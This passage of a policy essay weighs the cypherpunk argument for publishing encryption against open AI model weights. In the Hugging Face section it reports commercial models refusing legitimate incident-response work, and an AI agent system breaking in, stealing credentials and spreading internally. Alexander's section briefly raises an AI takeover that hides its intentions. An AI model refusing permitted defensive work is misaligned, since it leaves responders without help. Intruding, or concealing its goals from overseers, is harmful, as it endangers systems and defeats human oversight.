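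The privacy argument is strong, but Gladstein overstates some of his other claims. He writes that nobody can stop you from downloading a model from a site like Hugging Face, the main public repository of open weights, but China has blocked that site since 2023. Finney had this kind of pressure in mind. Gladstein also concedes that models small enough for a phone cannot yet run the assistants that activists need.

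### Similar arguments without a known source

Verdon's link to the cypherpunks is weaker than his seat on Metzger's board might suggest. He was a quantum-computing engineer at Google before he co-founded Extropic, which is developing a new kind of AI chip. He promoted e/acc under the name Based Beff Jezos until Forbes identified him in 2023. Reason's December 2024 interview *Guillaume Verdon* discusses his idea of a "Second Amendment for AI". The Second Amendment protects Americans' right to keep and bear arms, and Verdon argues by analogy that citizens should hold AI themselves so that no government or company has a monopoly on it.

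People on the cypherpunks list had made similar arguments. May quoted a member named Duncan Frissell, who wrote in 1994 that individuals gained power over the collective from "cheap guns, cars, computers, telecoms, and crypto". Verdon may have picked up such ideas from Metzger, but distrust of government and enthusiasm for the right to bear arms are common in America, so he may have had no particular source. The more distinctive part of e/acc, its talk of serving a "thermodynamic god" that created humanity, has no counterpart in the manifestos of Hughes or May.

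A closer match to the cypherpunk argument comes from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run AI models on their own hardware. For *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), Lee, Howison and colleagues collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from the forum, dated March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to sort the posts by topic, chose heavily discussed threads relevant to their questions, and analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments in detail. One researcher did all the qualitative coding, though the team met regularly to discuss it.

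Some users thought that companies that release weights make AI laws much harder to write, because once the models are out "enforcement becomes pointless". They also thought bad actors would exist whatever the law did. These are the first and third premises, but the users were arguing about things like SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, so this is only a resemblance.

The study also cannot show how common the view is, because threads with the most comments are probably more heated than average and the sample covers a small part of the forum. Lee and colleagues mostly report practical concerns. Users wanted models that would not change without warning, that kept their data at home and that did not refuse to write horror stories or erotica. One user calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity and would have cost $400 from the cheapest online provider.

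Some users also predicted that a ban would push models onto a black market, and they disliked having to trust "things from a random torrent". They meant this as an objection to regulation, but it also suggests that a ban would deter some people, as the sanctions on Tornado Cash did.

### Speed, defence and a pause

Buterin and Verdon both want to prevent any single company or government from controlling AI, but they disagree about whether speed is good in itself. Buterin's alternative to e/acc is defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power, such as secure software, air filters, cheap tests for new viruses, and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues that decentralised acceleration without the defensive part may prevent a dictatorship for a while. But if attacking is easier than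 defending, he argues, people will live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or somebody will offer to protect them and then stay in charge for good.

Buterin took seriously the objection that dangerous AI might arrive before the defences do. If the risk was high and powerful AI perhaps five years away, he would turn first to legal liability, placing much of it on the people who use AI, some on the companies that build or offer it, and perhaps some on the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to do harm. He was less worried about regulation of open models than many users of r/LocalLLaMA. Some of them thought SB 1047 was incompatible with open release. Buterin did not see the bill as a threat to open source, because its safety rules covered only models that had cost more than $100 million to train. He did complain that cost was already becoming a poor guide to what a model could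 do.

If liability were not enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years. In the version he describes in most detail, manufacturers would put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware, and the hardware would stop working unless it received three cryptographic signatures every week. Three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, would each supply one signature, so any of them could cause a pause by refusing to sign. Laptops and other consumer devices would be exempt.

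This would be a chokepoint, and it is hard to reconcile with Coin Center's principle. Buterin tried to limit the power it creates by having the same signatures work on every device, so that no government could keep its own army's machines running while everyone else's stopped. A cypherpunk might appreciate that cryptography would bind the authorities as well as the public, but would probably ask who chooses the three bodies.

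Buterin presents both liability and the pause as stopgaps. He expects whatever needs a supercomputer today to run on a laptop about five years later. He therefore agrees with May that the technology will eventually spread, and he wants to use the delay to build defences. He and Verdon later discussed these issues, including whether anyone should slow AI down, in a16z crypto's podcast debate *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*.

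### The industry letter of July 2026

The largest campaign for open weights owes much less to the cypherpunks. On 24 July 2026, 25 organisations including Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They argued that open weights increase competition, keep customers from depending on one supplier and let small firms and universities use advanced AI cheaply. They also said defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that an open ecosystem would keep the United States ahead in AI.

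The signatories cited the open-source programmers of the 1980s as a precedent, and noted with approval that the US military relies on open-source software. They wrote about organisations controlling their own data, but not about protecting anyone from the state. Their closest counterparts in the encryption fight were the software companies that lobbied Congress.

The signatories also had commercial reasons. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. Nvidia sells the chips used to run open models and, according to Gladstein, has also acquired Hugging Face. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed over the following weekend. This doesn't make the letter's arguments wrong, but it makes them poor evidence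 of a cypherpunk revival.

Encryption also comes up in more conventional Washington arguments. *Open-Source AI is a National Security Imperative*, a 2025 paper from the think tank Third Way, calls encryption an open-source success that the government was better off accepting than fighting. May would have agreed that the government should accept it, but not for national security reasons.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He thought banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His argument matches the third premise, although many open-weight advocates regard Anthropic as an opponent. Amodei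 wanted the government to keep powerful chips out of China, stop companies from copying models on an industrial scale through distillation (training one model on another's answers), and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Mike Masnick was not persuaded. In his reply, Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), he found it hypocritical for the industry to complain about distillation when it had trained its own models on whatever it could get. Anthropic itself had paid a large settlement over pirated books.

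The two sides agree that no one can recall a released model. The signatories of the Nvidia letter conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", and said the right response was to give defenders equally good models. Amodei concluded instead that developers should test a model before they release it. He doubted that wide access would always favour defenders. For example, an attacker might make a virus quickly, while a vaccine took years to reach everyone. He also accepted that testing would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to agree to it.

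## Does the argument hold for AI model weights?

The cypherpunk argument for publishing encryption had four premises: nobody can recall a program once it has spread, people abroad will supply whatever one country bans, restrictions mainly bind people who obey the law, and the freedom gained outweighs the harm. All four are partly true of model weights, but the premises about foreign supply and about freedom outweighing harm are much weaker for weights than they were for PGP.

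### Banning Kimi K3

A US ban on Moonshot's Kimi K3 would not erase private copies of the model, and Moonshot could not erase them either. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the company uploaded the full weights on 27 July 2026, so people in many countries have had months to copy them.

A closed model is much easier to withdraw than an open one. After the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a licence order on 12 June, the company switched off Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all its customers worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

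Still, keeping a copy of K3 is easier than using it. The model has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, or about a million floppy disks, whereas PGP fitted on one. An ordinary hard drive can store the weights, but to run the model at a useful speed, all of them must be loaded into fast memory. That requires a server full of high-end AI chips, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. A company or a rich criminal gang could buy one, but most people who want to use K3 have to rent access to it from a cloud service.

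A ban would therefore work mostly through companies. American cloud firms would have to stop offering K3, and the American Action Forum notes that US export controls have already expanded to cover remote computing services. Hugging Face would have to take down K3's files. People could still download them from a foreign site or a torrent, but many wouldn't bother, and businesses with lawyers wouldn't take the legal risk. Chips already sold would keep running K3 because they lack the remote shut-off that Buterin proposed, but the government could stop particular buyers from getting more.

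The ban would also affect K3's successors. Moonshot is in China and could ignore an American law, but it would lose customers and perhaps some of its reason to publish. Users could not easily continue developing the model without Moonshot. Volunteers in several countries helped write later versions of PGP because they had the source code and needed only skill and time. People can retrain K3 for particular jobs, including ones its makers tried to prevent, but they can't turn it into the next leading model without a great deal of computing power, so K3 would gradually become out of date.

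The first premise is true, but it establishes less than Hughes hoped. A government could leave every private copy alone and still stop most ordinary use, as the Treasury did with Tornado Cash. Khawam likewise concludes that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. According to Just Security, these controls would require developers to check who their users were, which would end open access while doing little about misuse at home.

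Critics of open release also treat permanence as a reason for caution. The Centre for Future Generations points out that community review generally makes ordinary open-source software safer, while users can easily strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. PGP users had every reason to install a new version when a programmer fixed a flaw, but a criminal with a dangerous model has no reason to replace it with a safer one. Honest users keep their copies too, though, and Anthropic's customers learned in June how quickly they could lose a model they only rented.

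### Who would release the next one

Phil Zimmermann could write the first version of PGP himself, but training a leading model takes far more than one person. In its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese lab DeepSeek wrote that the final training run in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which it valued at $5.6 million. A single chip would have needed more than 300 years. The $5.6 million excludes earlier research and failed experiments, and K3 has about four times as many weights as V3.

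In April 2024, Withers suggested in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that growing costs and secrecy might make open models fall further behind closed ones. So far the gap has stayed fairly short. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

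These figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers tune their models to the public tests. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

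The gap is short because a few companies keep choosing to publish. When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 4 November, it was only 64 days behind. The gap has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until somebody releases a better open model. If the Chinese labs stopped publishing, everyone could keep K3.1 Pro, but they would have to wait for a better model from an American company, currently about three months further back.

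The Chinese government has considered stopping companies from releasing their model weights. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release. On 16 October the government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the controls cover the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but exclude access through an API, which lets customers use a model on its maker's servers. If adopted, the controls might let Chinese companies sell foreigners access to such a model while preventing them from sharing its weights.

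Chinese officials may well apply the draft narrowly. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, describes the outright prohibitions as covering things like models trained on sensitive national data and agents that serve the military. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), thought Beijing was showing that it could cut off the supply, but not actually cutting it off. Vivek Chilukuri, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in summary by CNAS, saw the draft as a potential shift in China's long embrace of open models.

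The second premise assumed that a government imposing a ban would face programmers scattered around the world. With leading models, it faces a small number of companies, and most of the important ones are subject to the American or Chinese government. The best reply is that these two governments are rivals. China supports open weights partly as a hedge against American restrictions on computing power, according to the Jamestown Foundation, so American pressure could make it more willing to allow their release. There are also many more makers of open models than of closed ones, according to Interconnects AI, and only one of them needs to publish. But a smaller lab can replace Moonshot only if its model is good enough for the job.

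Decentralised training might one day remove the dependence on big labs. The chips in a data centre constantly swap results over connections much faster than the ordinary internet. Decentralised projects reduce this traffic by letting each group of machines train separately for many steps before the groups pool what they have learned. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used machines on three continents to train a model called INTELLECT-1. It had 10 billion weights, and K3 has 280 times as many. INTELLECT-1 shows that the method works, but a project of that size could not have trained K3 in Moonshot's place.

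### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best recent evidence for the third premise comes from a cyberattack. In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attacker's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events.

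Hugging Face's staff first tried leading commercial models, which Fortune (2026) identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials in the log had to leave the company.

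The rule stopped the people who were cleaning up but not the intruder, which is almost exactly what the cypherpunks would have predicted. But OpenAI later disclosed that its own models had driven the attack, including one it had not yet released. The intruder was therefore not a criminal with an open model, and keeping the weights secret had not prevented the attack.

Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Providers could solve part of the problem by verifying incident responders and relaxing the safeguards for them. The responders would still have to send the attacker's data to another company, and a small firm might not get approval in the middle of an emergency.

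The third premise still has a weakness, because an awkward tool will deter some lazy or unskilled criminals. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which defends open models, asks whether limiting access to one provider controls a capability or "only controls who can use it easily". Ease of use matters a great deal, but the worst attackers are the least likely to be deterred. Anthropic itself warns that the most dangerous model may be one that somebody trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military, and no rule about open weights would apply to such a model.

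### Tools that can attack

Encryption mainly protects people, but a model can also help someone commit a crime. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report on GLM 5.3, a successor to the model that helped Hugging Face. The researchers gave GLM 5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, each needing only one click from the victim.

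The same skill helps defenders, since a model that can exploit a security hole can also help find and close it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. But it always takes time for everyone to install a fix, and attackers can use that delay. Biological threats are worse, because protection against them can't be distributed to the world's population like a software update.

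Scott Alexander, who writes about AI risk, is neutral on open weights, though he expects them to cause trouble. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which he wrote for Astral Codex Ten a month after the industry letter of July 2026, he separates the danger of AI systems seizing power from the danger of people misusing them.

On the first, he doubts that open models change much at present, because nobody, whether hobbyist or big company, knows how to make powerful AI reliably do what people want. If the big companies did solve that problem, their lead of about six months would give them time to prepare for dangerous open models.

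Misuse worries him more, but he expects governments to act after the first serious incident. Hackers using open models might do billions of dollars of damage, and then "everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI". He makes a similar case about bioterrorism. The median death toll in Wikipedia's list of attacks by people outside government is zero, and he expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He thinks an AI-assisted anthrax mailing that killed two people instead of one would be enough to lead to a ban.

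He therefore prefers to focus limited political effort on the risk of an AI takeover, where a clever system would hide its intentions until it was too late to respond. He thinks that if safety advocates fought the supporters of open weights now, they would use up all their goodwill and lose anyway. He also agrees with the supporters that a person who owns an AI is freer than one who rents it from a company that can change the terms, and he would like to give them a chance to prove him wrong.

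This is a sensible argument about politics, but it depends on a ban still being useful when it comes, and a ban after a disaster cannot recall the model that caused it. Alexander could answer that an old model will matter less as defences improve, and he notes that people can use released weights without being able to build a better frontier model from them. That answer works well enough for hacking, but much less well for a model that can help somebody make a pandemic virus, since it would still be able to help after it was outdated.

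The main weakness in Alexander's case, which he concedes, is that there may be no small bioterrorist attack to serve as a warning before a very large one becomes possible, because bioterrorists are rare and AI is improving quickly. He thinks hacking will probably alarm people first. If he is wrong, the fourth premise fails badly, because the harm would be far greater than anything people feared from PGP.

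### Bernstein and the speech argument

Some defenders of open weights think the US Constitution protects publication even if it does more harm than good. They usually begin with *Bernstein v. United States*. As a doctoral student, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption algorithm called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with an academic paper. The State Department refused permission for both the code and the paper, and he sued under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

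Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, reviews the reasoning of the appeals panel that sided with Bernstein in 1999. The panel held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code did, but the judges answered that people write source code for other people to read as well as for computers to run. They expressly declined to rule on object code, the ones and zeros that a machine executes.

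Even for source code, the panel's opinion has no legal force, because the full court withdrew it. Other courts have followed its logic, with limits. In a 2001 case about a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, an appeals court agreed that the source code was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, reasoning that the order was aimed at what the program did and restricted speech only incidentally.

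Rozenshtein thinks weights have a weaker claim than source code. He prints a few lines of Python that define a toy model beside the list of numbers that make up its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the program, but even an expert cannot read the numbers. People share weights mainly so that computers can run them. He concedes that restricting weights might violate the rights of people who want to use a model, but answers that most users access models through the cloud and don't need the weights. That answer hardly applies to Gladstein's dissident, who cannot safely use the cloud.

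*Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a 2025 analysis of licensing, also concludes that the First Amendment likely protects algorithms but not weights. Another essay on Lawfare disagrees, arguing that language models are made out of human expression and produce more of it, so they have a claim to be "pure speech", which American courts protect very strongly. The essay admits that this is contestable. Vagle still considered the question unclear in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026), and recommended building free-speech protections into any licensing system in case weights turn out to be protected.

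Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, wants people to bring such cases but thinks they need better arguments than "code is speech". He dismissed that slogan as "copium" (a comforting delusion) in a post quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Advocates would also have to win on the facts, since a court could accept that weights are speech and still allow a narrow restriction on a dangerous model. A victory would bind only American officials, so Moonshot could not use the First Amendment to take the Chinese Commerce Ministry to court.

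### Whittaker on open AI and power

Meredith Whittaker is president of Signal, whose messaging app gives millions of people strong encryption, and she firmly opposes giving governments a way around that encryption. She is much more sceptical about open AI. David Widder, Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that the virtues of open-source software do not straightforwardly carry over to AI.

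Some critics accept that open models can be more transparent and easier to reuse and adapt. But someone who downloads a model still lacks the data, paid labour and huge amounts of computing power that went into it. Large companies own most of these resources and control much of the software developers use to build AI. When outsiders improve an open model, the company that released it can use their work too. In this view, releasing weights can spread a company's influence without much changing the concentration of power in the industry.

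The usual reply is that open weights make the people who use AI less dependent on a few providers. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers handle about 88 per cent of API use by American businesses. A company that runs its own model can keep working when one of them raises its prices or blocks a request. The article's author works for Reflection, a developer of open models, so he has an interest in this argument, but Hugging Face's experience in July supports it.

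Both arguments can be right, because they are about different kinds of power. Someone with a local model can keep her questions private and ignore the maker's later decisions, which is most of what Hughes wanted from encryption. She still depends on a big lab for the next model, and the Centre for Future Generations warns that if Europe relied on Chinese weights, it would only exchange one dependency for another. This dependence hardly matters to a dissident planning a protest tonight, but it matters more to a government that wants its schools and hospitals to run on AI for decades, since it needs a supplier that will still be publishing models in ten years.
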